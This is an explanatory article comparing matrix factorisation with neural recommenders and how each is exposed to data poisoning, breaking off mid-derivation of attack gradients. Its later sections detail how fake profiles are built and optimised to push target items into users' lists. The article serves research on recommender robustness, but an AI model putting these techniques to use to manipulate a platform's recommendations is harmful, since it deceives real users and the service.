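# Neural recommender systems and matrix factorisation: how nonlinear models change exposure to fake data

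## Latent factors, recommendation lists and fake users

A recommender system picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming service or the products in a shop. Some systems work from descriptions of the items, like a film's genre and cast. Others use collaborative filtering, which uses records of what many people have chosen to predict what a particular person will choose. Collaborative filtering needs no information about the items themselves and is generally more accurate. But the records come from accounts, and a service that lets the public open accounts cannot be sure that each one reflects someone's real preferences. A person who controls a few dozen accounts can add interactions of their choosing to the data the system learns from.

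Researchers have studied this weakness since the early 2000s, at first in fairly simple models. Many services now use neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether this makes recommendations easier or harder to manipulate.

### The user-item matrix and the top-K list

Collaborative filtering starts from the user-item matrix, a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. MovieLens-100K, a classic set of film ratings, has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021, *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*). Those ratings fill about 6 per cent of the table's 1.6 million cells. The larger MovieLens-1M has a million ratings, which fill only about 4.5 per cent of its table. Researchers call this emptiness sparsity, and recommending amounts to predicting what belongs in the empty cells.

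The values in the filled cells depend on how the service gathers its data. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by the user, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback records only whether a user interacted with an item, such as by clicking on, buying or viewing it, and not how much the user liked it. Implicit data are far more plentiful because users do not have to rate anything, but they are harder to learn from. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky described the difficulties they had in building a recommender for television shows. A person who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, so the data contain no reliable negatives. The positives are noisy too, since a viewer may have fallen asleep with the television on. A high viewing count also does not necessarily mean a strong preference,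 because someone may watch a favourite film only once but watch a series they merely tolerate every week.

Experiments often also discard the counts, recording a one for any interaction and a zero for none. Huang and colleagues did this even to MovieLens, where one-star and five-star ratings both became ones. This simplifies the attacker's task, because they only have to choose which items each fake account interacts with.

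To make a recommendation, the system computes a score for every item in the user's row, drops the items the user already has, sorts the rest and shows the K items with the highest scores. The list depends only on the order of the scores. K is often 10, in which case the user sees neither the item in eleventh place nor the one in last place, and an attacker who wants an item on the list only needs to raise its score above that of the item in tenth place.

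### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation computes the scores from two short lists of numbers. Each user u has a list p_u, each item i has a list q_i of the same length, and the score is their dot product:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Such a list is called an embedding or, in older terms, a latent factor vector. Each position in it is a latent factor, a dimension of taste that the model infers from the pattern of choices without human labels.

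Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the idea with two imaginary factors. One runs from serious to escapist films, the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. Their fictitious user Gus likes escapist films aimed at men. Suppose his embedding is (0.9, 0.8), where positive numbers mean "escapist" and "aimed at men". Illustrative embeddings for three films then give these scores:

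| Film | Escapist | Aimed at men | Score for Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.29 |
| *Braveheart* | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| *The Color Purple* | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.27 |

In this picture the score predicts how far above or below the film's average a user will rate it, so Gus should love the first film, rate the second near its average and hate the third. Real models have more factors, typically between 20 and 200, and many have no obvious meaning, though some do. When Koren and colleagues factorised the ratings that Netflix released for a public competition, the strongest factor had lowbrow comedies and horror at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other.

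With 20 factors, a matrix factorisation model of MovieLens-100K uses 52,500 numbers to approximate a matrix of 1.6 million cells. This compression makes prediction possible because the model has too few parameters to store each user's history separately, so users with overlapping histories end up with similar embeddings, as do items with overlapping audiences. It also means that one user's clicks can change the recommendations other users see.

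To find the numbers in the scoring formula, the designer chooses an objective, a quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. Two objectives recur throughout the research on fake data.

Weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), the method of Hu and colleagues, tries to reproduce the table itself. Let y_ui be 1 if user u interacted with item i and 0 if not. Training looks for the embeddings that

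minimise Σ c_ui (y_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ (Σ ‖p_u‖² + Σ ‖q_i‖²)

where the first sum runs over every cell, empty ones included. The term with λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from merely memorising its data (this is the "regularised" in the name). The weight c_ui expresses confidence. Hu and colleagues set it to 1 + α r_ui, where r_ui is the number of times that the user watched the show, and found that α = 40 worked well. A single viewing then carries a weight of 41 and an empty cell a weight of 1, so the model pays dearly for missing an interaction and little for scoring an untouched item too high. The fitting itself is simple. With the item embeddings held fixed, an exact formula gives the best user embeddings, and the other way round, so the procedure alternates between the two, typically for about ten rounds.

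The second objective treats recommendation as a matter of order. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, objected that the zeros which WRMF has to reproduce include the very items that the system should later recommend. A model flexible enough to fit the table exactly would score all of them 0 and could not rank them; only the penalty on large numbers prevents this. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, uses triples: a user u, an item i that the user chose, and an item j that the user did not. For matrix factorisation (BPR-MF) training looks for the embeddings that

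maximise Σ ln σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j) − λ‖Θ‖²

where Θ stands for all the embeddings together and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the user prefers i to j. Gus's gap of 1.28 between *Dumb and Dumber* and *Braveheart* corresponds to a probability of 0.78. Training draws triples at random and makes a small correction after each: the chosen item's embedding moves in the direction of the user's, the other item's embedding moves the opposite way, and the step shrinks as the model gets the order right. On a sample of Netflix data with 10,000 users, Rendle and colleagues reported that BPR-MF with 8 factors ranked about as well as WRMF with 128, though the comparison came from the inventors of the method.

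*Revisiting BPR* (2024), a replicability study, calls objectives like WRMF's pointwise and those like BPR's pairwise. The same fake click therefore enters training differently. WRMF treats it as one heavily weighted matrix cell to reproduce, while BPR-MF uses it in a series of comparisons, each of which places the clicked item above one that the fake account did not click.

Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, note that carefully tuned linear models can still match or beat neural ones on certain benchmarks. In their own experiments, weighting mainly helped small models, while large models did about as well without it, sometimes better. The neural alternatives, of which neural collaborative filtering (NCF) is the best known, replace the dot product with a neural network or use one to compute the embeddings.

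### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding crafted data to the training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Older papers on recommenders call it a shilling or injection attack. The attacker controls some accounts and gives each a fake profile, the set of interactions recorded for that account. A fake profile usually contains the target item, which the attacker wants the system to recommend, and filler items, which link the target to the tastes of real users. The motive is commercial, since producers want their goods recommended regardless of quality, as Lam and Riedl (2004) pointed out in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. They also noted that Amazon had already found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice.

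Lam and Riedl distinguish between pushing an item, so that more users see it, and "nuking" one, so that fewer do. They add that an attacker, perhaps a competitor, might try to make recommendations worse overall until users stop trusting the service. Most later work deals with promotion. Huang and colleagues justify this focus by noting that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others, because a recommendation list has a fixed number of places.

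Studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows, which makes their results hard to compare. An attacker may know the data, the model, both or neither. Lam and Riedl assumed an attacker who cannot see the rating matrix but can obtain broad statistics about it. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the full matrix and the network's structure and settings. They then relaxed this assumption, hiding most of the ratings in one test and having the attacker guess the wrong number of layers in another. An attacker who does not know the real system can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and design the fake profiles using that. The attack transfers if those profiles also work on the victim model, which is the one the service trains.

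The budget has two parts, attack size and profile length. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of real users. Experiments tend to use 0.5 to 5 per cent; on MovieLens-100K, 1 per cent is 9 accounts and 5 per cent is 47. Profile length is the number of items in each profile. Huang and colleagues allowed 30 filler items besides the target in most of their tests, while Lam and Riedl added 25 to 100 accounts and had each one rate every film in the system.

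Poisoning with fake profiles leaves real users' histories intact but changes the embeddings the model learns, and therefore the recommendations shown to people who have never had any contact with the attacker. An attacker can instead tamper with a real user's history after training, which is sometimes called profile pollution. This changes the input used to compute that user's recommendations, so the attacker has to repeat it for every victim.

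### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

The early attacks followed rules of thumb and, unlike later optimised attacks, did not calculate how a fake profile would affect a trained model. In Lam and Riedl's random attack of 2004, each fake account gave the target an extreme rating and rated the other items, called fillers, at random around a mean of 3.6 stars. Their average attack, also from 2004, centred each filler rating on that item's own average, which made the fake users look more like real ones. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, reported in January 2005 that the average attack was significantly more effective. By 2006 researchers had added the bandwagon attack, which includes very popular items among the fillers so that each fake profile overlaps with many real ones. Implicit feedback contains no ratings, so the random and average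 attacks, which differ only in their ratings, become the same attack.

Burke and colleagues use a small example to show why overlap helps. Alice wants a book recommendation from a system that copies the opinion of the most similar user. Her nearest match among seven genuine users rated a certain book 0.0, so the system would not suggest it. The book's author then adds five profiles, one of which agrees with Alice on everything she has rated and gives the book 1.0. That profile becomes her nearest match, and the system recommends the book. The same profiles would have failed against a system that compares items instead of users, and Lam and Riedl's experiments also found the item-based method generally more robust. So there was already evidence in 2004 that the choice of model affects how much harm a given set of fake profiles can do, though both models were simple.

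### Hit ratio

Early studies often measured an attack's success by the change in the target item's predicted rating, but Lam and Riedl saw little point in moving an item that ranks 500th when the user reads only the first ten entries. The usual measure today is the hit ratio (HR@K). For a single target item, it is the share of real users whose top K recommendations include that item. For a set of targets, it is usually the share whose top K include at least one of them. This gives larger numbers, so the two versions are not directly comparable.

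Hit ratios can be very low. Before any attack, Huang and colleagues measured an HR@10 of 0.0025 on MovieLens-100K, averaged over ten randomly chosen films and 30 trainings of a neural recommender. At that rate, a film reaches about two of the 943 users. If the lists were spread evenly over all 1,682 films, each film would reach about six users, but popular films take more than an even share. A random attack with 47 fake accounts raised the figure to 0.0078, or about seven users, and a bandwagon attack of the same size raised it to 0.0081. Both attacks roughly tripled the hit ratio, which amounts to about five more users for 47 fake accounts. The gain depended on the fake accounts' clicks on the target itself. When the accounts no longer included the target by default, the random attack left the hit ratio at 0.0025.

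These numbers describe only one neural model, so they do not show whether the same accounts would have manipulated matrix factorisation more easily. Neural recommenders may be more exposed to fake data than matrix factorisation, because a flexible model can learn the patterns in fake profiles and an attacker can tailor the profiles to it. They may instead be less exposed, if nonlinear layers weaken the effect of carefully crafted profiles. The two could also be about equally exposed if the data matters more than the architecture, since all these models learn from the same table and a profile that links the target item to real users' tastes can work on any of them.

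## How neural recommenders are built

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Without that function, the whole chain would reduce to a single multiplication. Recommenders differ in where they put the network and what data they feed it.

### Neural collaborative filtering

He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, replaced the dot product with a neural network. They argued that a dot product with few factors cannot represent some patterns of similarity between users. In their example, users 2 and 3 have the most similar histories, followed by users 1 and 2, then users 1 and 3. With two factors, the three embeddings therefore fan out in the order 1, 2, 3. A fourth user resembles user 1 most, user 3 less and user 2 least. But placing user 4 closest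 to user 1 also puts it nearer to user 2 than to user 3, so matrix factorisation with two factors cannot reproduce this order. The researchers acknowledged that more factors would solve the problem but worried that the model would then fit its training data too closely.

NeuMF, the best-known form of NCF, joins a dot-product branch to a multilayer branch and computes a score in four steps.

1. The input is a pair of one-hot vectors. The user's vector has one position for every user and is zero everywhere except for a one at that user's position, and the item's vector works the same way. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a table of embeddings picks out one row, so this step simply looks up the embeddings. NeuMF looks up two pairs: p_u^G and q_i^G for the dot-product branch, p_u^M and q_i^M for the multilayer branch.
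2. The dot-product branch multiplies its pair entry by entry, g = p_u^G ⊙ q_i^G, but does not yet add up the results.
3. The multilayer branch joins its pair end to end, z_1 = [p_u^M ; q_i^M], and passes the result through several layers, z_l = ReLU(W_l z_(l−1) + b_l). The function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
4. The output layer joins the two branches and takes a weighted sum, score(u, i) = σ(h · [g ; z_L]), where z_L is the output of the last hidden layer and h is a list of learned weights.

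The σ in the last step maps the score to the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the scores, so it does not affect the top-K list. The weights that h gives to the dot-product branch do not make that branch more expressive either. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* that multiplying these weights into the embeddings would give the same scores. Only the ReLU layers therefore set NeuMF apart from matrix factorisation.

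A single ReLU unit shows how a neural recommender can differ from a dot product. Suppose the unit computes max(0, p + q − 1), where p is the user's number and q is the film's. For Gus, the imaginary film fan whose taste for escapism is 0.9, it gives 0.8 for *Dumb and Dumber* (0.9) and 0 for *Braveheart* (−0.7). If training moved *Braveheart* from −0.7 to −0.2, its dot product with Gus would rise by 0.45, but the unit would still give 0. Any change in an item's embedding affects the dot product in proportion to the user's own numbers, but a ReLU network's output stays flat in some regions, whose location depends on weights that all users and items share.

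The network's shared weights are far fewer than the numbers in the embeddings. In a small version that He and colleagues describe, each user and each item has an embedding of 16 numbers in the multilayer branch and another of 8 in the dot-product branch, and the layers narrow from 32 units to 16 to 8. On MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and 3,706 films, this version has about 234,000 numbers in its embeddings and fewer than 2,000 in its network.

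The multilayer branch needs its hidden layers. Without them, its score is a weighted sum of the user's numbers plus a weighted sum of the item's. The user's part is the same for every item, so all users would get the same ranking. He et al. tested this version on MovieLens-1M and found it no better than recommending the most popular films. Adding one hidden layer made it far more accurate, and further layers helped a little more. Stacked layers without ReLU did much worse than layers with it, as expected, since they are equivalent to a single linear layer.

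NeuMF's objective is pointwise, like that of WRMF, but it treats each cell as a yes-or-no question. With ŷ_ui for the model's score and y_ui for the true cell, as in WRMF, training looks for the embeddings and weights that

minimise −Σ [y_ui ln ŷ_ui + (1 − y_ui) ln(1 − ŷ_ui)]

The sum covers all the interactions and a random sample of empty cells, typically four per interaction, redrawn in each round. A click appears only as a label y_ui, the target for the model's output. The model takes only the user and item identities as input, so a user's history can affect its predictions only through training.

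### Autoencoders

An autoencoder takes a user's whole history as input. An encoder network compresses the history into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network expands that list back to full length. Because the short list cannot hold every detail, the reconstruction fills some empty cells with high values, and the items in those cells become the recommendations.

Mult-VAE, which Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, works on rows of the user-item matrix. From user u's row of ones and zeros, x_u, the encoder computes two lists, a mean μ_u and a spread s_u. During training, the model draws random noise ε and sets

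z_u = μ_u + ε ⊙ s_u

so that the compressed history is slightly different each time. The decoder, a multilayer network f, turns z_u into one number per item, and a function called softmax converts these into probabilities that add up to one:

π_i = exp(f_i(z_u)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(z_u))

For each user, training then looks for the weights that

maximise Σ_i x_ui ln π_i − β KL

The first term, averaged over the noise, rewards the model for giving high probability to items the user clicked. Since the probabilities have a fixed total, the model can raise one item's probability only by lowering others. The KL term measures how far the distribution of z_u is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the weight of this term. Liang and colleagues start with β at 0, raise it slowly and stop when accuracy on validation data peaks. They found that without some such restraint, an autoencoder tends to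 put all its probability on the items already in the row, which is useless for recommending new ones.

The system runs a user's row through the model and recommends the N items with the highest reconstructed values, as Carraro et al. (2020) describe in *Conditioned Variational Autoencoder for top-N item recommendation*. The model computes each user's embedding from their row instead of storing it, so it can serve someone who joined after training.

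Mult-VAE also generalises matrix factorisation. Liang and colleagues note that a linear decoder with a squared-error objective recovers the classical model. Even in the nonlinear version, the decoder's last layer takes the dot product of the processed history and each item's list of weights. The earlier layers compute the user's side of that product nonlinearly.

An item-based autoencoder, or ItemAE, works on columns. It takes the list of all accounts that interacted with an item and outputs a reconstructed column with a score for every user. Fake accounts have their own positions in the target item's column, so their clicks are part of the input the model uses to score that item for every user. In Mult-VAE, by contrast, a fake profile is a separate row, and no real user's row contains any part of it.

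### LightGCN and the user-item graph

The user-item matrix can also be drawn as a graph, with a node for each user and item and a line connecting a user to an item for each interaction. Graph models compute embeddings by passing numbers along these lines. The early ones used nonlinear layers. LightGCN, introduced in 2020, removed the nonlinear activations and weight matrices from an earlier graph model and kept only the averaging, as Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023) explain in their replication study, *LightGCN*.

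Every user and item starts with a learned embedding e^(0), as in matrix factorisation. In each round, a user's new embedding is a weighted combination of the embeddings of the items the user clicked:

e_u^(k+1) = Σ e_i^(k) / √(|N_u| |N_i|)

where the sum runs over those items, |N_u| is the number of items the user clicked and |N_i| is the number of users who clicked item i. The square root keeps busy users and popular items from dominating. Items update in the same way from the users who clicked them. After a few rounds, the model averages each node's embeddings from all the rounds, the starting one included, and scores a pair by the dot product of the results.

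In LightGCN, one round of mixing adds the items a user clicked to that user's embedding, and a second brings in other users who clicked the same items. For a fixed graph, the final embeddings are linear combinations of the starting ones, so LightGCN is in effect matrix factorisation with smoothed embeddings. It is usually classed as a neural recommender because it descends from graph neural networks, but it has no nonlinear layer. The graph also contains fake accounts' clicks. If ten real users and forty fake ones clicked a film, four-fifths of the accounts that go into the film's updated embedding are fake, however training has changed the starting values. Later graph models often add contrastive training, an extra objective that compares altered versions of the same graph.

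### Two-tower models

A two-tower model keeps the dot product and makes the embeddings nonlinear. One network, f, turns what the service knows about the user into an embedding, and a second, g, does the same for the item:

score(u, i) = f(x_u) · g(x_i)

The inputs x_u and x_i may contain identities, a summary of past clicks, a job title, a product description or anything else the designer has. This design appeals to large services mainly because the towers stay separate until the last step. A service can compute all the item embeddings in advance and run only the user tower when a user arrives. Search algorithms for large dot products then find the best items among millions without scoring each one. Rendle and colleagues reported in 2020 that this typically takes a few milliseconds, and they knew of no comparable shortcut for a multilayer score. A multilayer score is also slower to compute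 for a single pair, because the number of operations grows with the square of the embedding length, whereas for a dot product it grows in proportion to the length.

### Sequence models and generative recommenders

Matrix factorisation and Mult-VAE ignore the order of clicks. Sequence models use it, most often by means of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The input is the user's recent clicks in order, each represented by an item embedding x_1, x_2, and so on. For each position t, the transformer computes a weight for every position j up to and including t,

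a_tj = softmax_j((W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_j) / √d)

and replaces x_t with the weighted combination Σ_j a_tj W_V x_j. Here d is the length of the lists and the three W's are learned tables of weights. A nonlinear layer follows, and the whole block repeats several times. A click on a tent can thus give extra weight to an earlier click on hiking boots and little to one on a toaster.

The result is an embedding for the user at that moment, and the final score is often a dot product again. *SISA-Rec* (2026), for instance, computes a user vector from the sequence and takes its dot product with an item vector that also includes features of the item's meaning.

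Generative recommenders go further and produce the recommended item piece by piece. The designer first gives every item a short sequence of codes, a semantic ID, usually arranged so that similar items have codes in common. The model then predicts the next item's codes one at a time:

P(item | history) = P(c_1 | history) × P(c_2 | c_1, history) × …

Beam search keeps the most probable partial sequences at each step and drops the rest. An item's probability no longer comes from a single dot product, because each code passes through the network and affects the prediction of the next one. Semantic IDs and ordered histories also give an attacker other ways to influence the model, through item content and the order of clicks.

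### Two distinctions

The models differ in where they apply nonlinearity. NeuMF applies it in the score, using a network to combine the user and item embeddings. Autoencoders, two-tower models and most sequence models apply it in the encoder, which computes an embedding before a final dot product. Matrix factorisation and LightGCN have no nonlinearity. A finding about "neural recommenders" may therefore depend heavily on which models a study tested, and a result for LightGCN cannot show what nonlinear layers do.

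The models also differ in how they use interactions. Matrix factorisation and NCF use them only as training labels, so a fake click can affect a recommendation only by changing what the model learns. The other models also take interactions as input.

| Model | Where the nonlinearity is | How interactions enter |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | nowhere | labels only |
| NeuMF | score | labels only |
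| Mult-VAE | encoder | labels, and the user's row as input |
| ItemAE | encoder | labels, and the item's column as input |
| LightGCN | nowhere | labels, and the whole graph as input |
| Two-tower | encoder | labels, and input if a tower receives click histories |
| Sequence model | encoder | labels, and the user's ordered clicks as input |
| Generative recommender | encoder and score | labels, and the user's ordered clicks as input |

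When Mult-VAE or a sequence model makes a recommendation, its input is the real user's own history. Fake accounts cannot change that history, only the weights that process it. ItemAE and LightGCN also take in other accounts' clicks, so fake profiles affect both the weights and the input.

### Does a neural score improve accuracy?

He and colleagues reported that NeuMF was on average 4.5 and 4.9 per cent better than two strong forms of matrix factorisation. They hid each user's latest interaction, mixed the hidden item with 100 random items the user had not touched, and had the model rank all 101. Most of the later dispute relied on the same test. HR@10 is the share of users whose hidden item ranks in the top ten. It measures how well the model predicts real behaviour and does not involve an attacker's target item. The data were MovieLens-1M and a set of 1.5 million image pins by 55,187 Pinterest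 users.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort, and tuned simple methods often beat six of those, including NeuMF. NeuMF's published code used the test results to set when training stopped, which inflates accuracy. When they corrected this, NeuMF lost narrowly on Pinterest to two simple methods, one of which recommends items similar to those the user already has. On MovieLens-1M, it clearly beat the simplest methods but lost to SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

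The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20 per cent, but its lead over SLIM was small and depended on the measure. On Netflix data it found 26.3 per cent of users' hidden items in the top 20, against 25.5 per cent for SLIM. SLIM was slightly ahead for the top 20 on a measure that gives more credit for items near the top of the list. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to a larger set and similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

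In 2020 Rendle and colleagues tested the dot product by training matrix factorisation with the same loss and the same kind of random negatives as NeuMF, so that only the scoring function differed. They tuned it on separate validation data. Matrix factorisation beat the multilayer score at every embedding size on both datasets. It also beat NeuMF in all but one measurement, where a version of NeuMF that starts from two separately trained models scored slightly higher. Larger embeddings kept improving the properly regularised model, contrary to what He and colleagues had feared.

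Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2021), in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*, retrained the models and got nearly the same result.

| Model | Source of the figure | HR@10, MovieLens-1M | HR@10, Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | Anelli and colleagues | 0.454 | 0.274 |
| NeuMF, best published | He and colleagues | 0.730 | 0.880 |
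| NeuMF, rerun | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.872 |
| NeuMF, rerun | Anelli and colleagues | 0.695 | 0.870 |
| Matrix factorisation | Rendle and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.890 |
| Matrix factorisation | Anelli and colleagues | 0.731 | 0.890 |

The accuracy gaps are modest. On MovieLens-1M, the two models that Anelli and colleagues trained differ by roughly 216 of 6,040 users, but the difference favours matrix factorisation, contrary to the original claim. They also found that NCF recommended a wider range of items and gave users more varied lists, although matrix factorisation was more accurate even on rarely chosen items.

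A neural network can approximate any continuous function, but it needs a great deal of data to learn a dot product, which matrix factorisation has built in. Rendle and colleagues used an artificial task to show why a network can lose to the dot product. They generated random embeddings, computed their dot products, added noise and trained a multilayer network to predict the result. With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 simulated users, the network's error was still more than 0.02 above that of the true dot product. For comparison, contestants in the Netflix competition needed about a year to reduce their error by 0.01. Rendle and colleagues acknowledged that better tuning might improve NeuMF and that other datasets might favour it.

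Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*, replied with theory. They proved that when the embeddings and layers become infinitely wide, both models approach predictors of the same form. A training example then affects the score of another user-item pair by an amount that depends only on whether the two share a user, an item or neither:

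K((u, i), (u′, i′)) = a + b · 1[i = i′] + c · 1[u = u′]

The formulas for the two models differ only in their constants. For matrix factorisation, a is 0 and b and c are 1, while for NCF with joined embeddings, a is about 0.32 and b and c are about 0.34. This is weaker support for treating the models alike than it may appear, because the formula simply adds a contribution from the user to one from the item. In this limit, all users would get the same ranking of items they have not tried, and a real recommender needs to do better. Xu and colleagues concluded that the practical difference between the models more likely comes from the solutions that training finds.

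In their other results, the better model depends on the task. For filling in missing cells for a fixed set of users and items, as most public benchmarks require, their error bound shrinks faster with more data for matrix factorisation. When test pairs are newly drawn and training corrects for which items users had a chance to see, the bound favours NCF. Their experiment on the first kind of task used MovieLens-100K and ranked every film instead of a sample, and matrix factorisation beat NCF on all the ranking measures.

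More elaborate scores have since returned in another form. *LiNR* (2024), a paper on LinkedIn's retrieval system, accepts that a plain multilayer score had done worse than a tuned dot product. Its designers instead passed each embedding through a network of its own and multiplied the outputs entry by entry, which they say reliably beats the dot product after tuning. They also used a mixture of logits, which computes several dot products for each pair and weights them with a network:

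score(u, i) = Σ_k π_k(u, i) (p_u^k · q_i^k)

*Retrieval with Learned Similarities* (2024) proves that such mixtures can approximate any table of scores, but not that training will find the right mixture. The argument for the multilayer score failed for the same reason, because a model does not necessarily learn every function it can represent.

On present evidence, NeuMF is no more accurate than well-tuned matrix factorisation on the standard benchmarks. Many experiments with fake data use NeuMF as their neural model. If a study tunes one model carefully and the other poorly, a difference in how much fake profiles affect them may come from the tuning rather than the architecture.

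### What large platforms run

A large service usually recommends items in stages. Retrieval picks hundreds of candidates from the full catalogue, a ranking model puts them in order, and a re-ranking step may adjust the final list. Recent papers from companies describe using transformers and generative models in these stages.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that generative retrieval supplies 57 per cent of everything users are shown at Kwai Brazil, a short-video service, with ranking and re-ranking applied after retrieval. *TGR* (2026) reports that Tencent has fully rolled out a generative retrieval model on a commercial media platform. For each request, beam search produces 50 code sequences. Retrieval still ends with a search among embeddings, in which the system adds up the embeddings of the codes in each sequence and finds the ten items closest to the sum, giving up to 500 candidates.

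*TriGen* (2026) describes a generative recommender that has served the main traffic of an e-commerce platform since July 2026, after a five-day test in six countries in which revenue rose by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. *LazFormer* (2026) reports a two-week test of a five-layer transformer against the existing three-layer model in the ranking stage of another large shopping platform. Orders rose by 3.4 per cent, but each machine could handle 12 per cent fewer requests. *T-REX* (2026) reports a production test of a transformer that generates a sequence of grocery categories for a shopper's basket, with a sales lift about 23 per cent higher than that of typical Amazon-wide recommenders.

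These are companies' accounts of their own systems, not a survey of the industry, and smaller services may well still use matrix factorisation. The reported gains do not measure how these models compare with matrix factorisation, because Kwai and both shopping platforms tested them against systems that were already neural. The accounts do show how far the largest platforms have moved from the models used in most experiments on fake data. Those experiments typically train a single model on a fixed table and take its top K items, whereas on a platform with several stages the target item has to get through retrieval and then still rank highly.

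## How a fake profile changes a trained model

In an optimised attack, unlike a random or bandwagon one, the attacker calculates how each fake click would change real users' recommendations and adjusts the fake profiles accordingly. In matrix factorisation and NCF, fake accounts can affect real users' recommendations only through training, so the calculation has to include the training process. It therefore also describes how a fake profile changes each kind of model.

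### One optimisation inside another

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's task as two nested problems. Let Y be the matrix of real interactions, F the matrix of fake profiles with one row per fake account, and θ all the numbers the model learns. The attacker looks for the profiles F that

minimise L_attack(θ*)

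where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(Y; θ) + L_train(F; θ)

The inner problem is ordinary training, and L_train can be any of the objectives from the earlier sections. The service trains on real and fake rows together because it cannot tell them apart. The attacker solves the outer problem, whose objective L_attack depends only on the trained model's scores for real users, because what the system recommends to the fake accounts does not matter to the attacker.

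The hit ratio would be the natural choice for L_attack, but it changes only when the target item enters or leaves somebody's list. Most small changes to a profile leave it exactly where it was, so it gives the attacker no hint about which way to go. Tang and colleagues use a smooth substitute. With s_ui for the score of user u and item i, and t for the target item,

L_attack = −Σ_u ln( exp(s_ut) / Σ_i exp(s_ui) )

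where the outer sum runs over real users. The loss falls whenever the target's score rises relative to the scores of other items, even if the target is still far from the list. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, stay closer to the list itself. Their loss compares the target only with the items currently in each user's top N, and each comparison adds a penalty close to 1 if the target scores well below the listed item and close to 0 if it scores well above.

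The attacker cannot try every combination of fake profiles. With 100 fake accounts and 300 items, there are 30,000 cells to fill with a one or a zero, which gives 2^30,000 combinations. Researchers instead let the cells temporarily take any value and compute the gradient, which lists how fast L_attack would change with each cell. They move the cells a little in the direction that lowers the loss, retrain the surrogate model, repeat the process with a new gradient, and turn the values back into ones and zeros. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this two-level formulation and uses WRMF as its main surrogate, but adds a third level in which the attacker optimises against the worst case among models close to the surrogate.

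Some attacks adjust the fake profiles without retraining the model, treating its trained parameters as fixed. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, calls this single-level optimisation and considers the assumption unrealistic, but notes that two-level methods need far more computation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the same nested problem for neural networks in general, along with methods that approximate the answer without fully solving the inner training problem.

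### Gradients for matrix factorisation

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) worked out such gradients for matrix factorisation on explicit ratings. To measure the worst case, they assumed an attacker who knows the data, the learning algorithm and its settings.

They gave the attacker three possible aims. An availability attack tries to make the system useless by pushing its predictions for unrated items as far as possible from what they would have been:

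R_av = Σ (s_ui − s̄_ui)²

where s̄_ui is the prediction without fake data. An integrity attack raises or lowers the predictions for chosen items:

R_in = Σ_u Σ_j w_j s_uj

with a positive weight w_j for an item to promote and a negative one for an item to demote. A hybrid attack maximises μ_1 R_av + μ_2 R_in. If μ_1 is negative, the attacker tries to move the chosen item while disturbing all other predictions as little as possible.

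To find the gradient, one has to know how the trained embeddings depend on the fake ratings. That is awkward, because the embeddings come out of a long fitting procedure. Li and colleagues used a property of the end point. Once the fit has converged, no small change to any embedding can improve it, so the derivative of the training objective with respect to each embedding is zero. Mathematicians call this a first-order condition. For an item i it can be rearranged into

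q_i = (λI + Σ_u p_u p_uᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_u r_ui p_u

where r_ui is a rating and both sums run over every account, real or fake, that rated the item. If embeddings had only one number each, this would be a simple fraction, Σ r_ui p_u divided by λ + Σ p_u². For longer embeddings, p_u p_uᵀ is the square table of all products of the numbers in p_u, I is the identity matrix, and the inverse takes the place of the division.

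Suppose a fake account v now raises its rating of item i slightly. The item's embedding changes at the rate

∂q_i/∂r_vi = (λI + Σ_u p_u p_uᵀ)⁻¹ p_v

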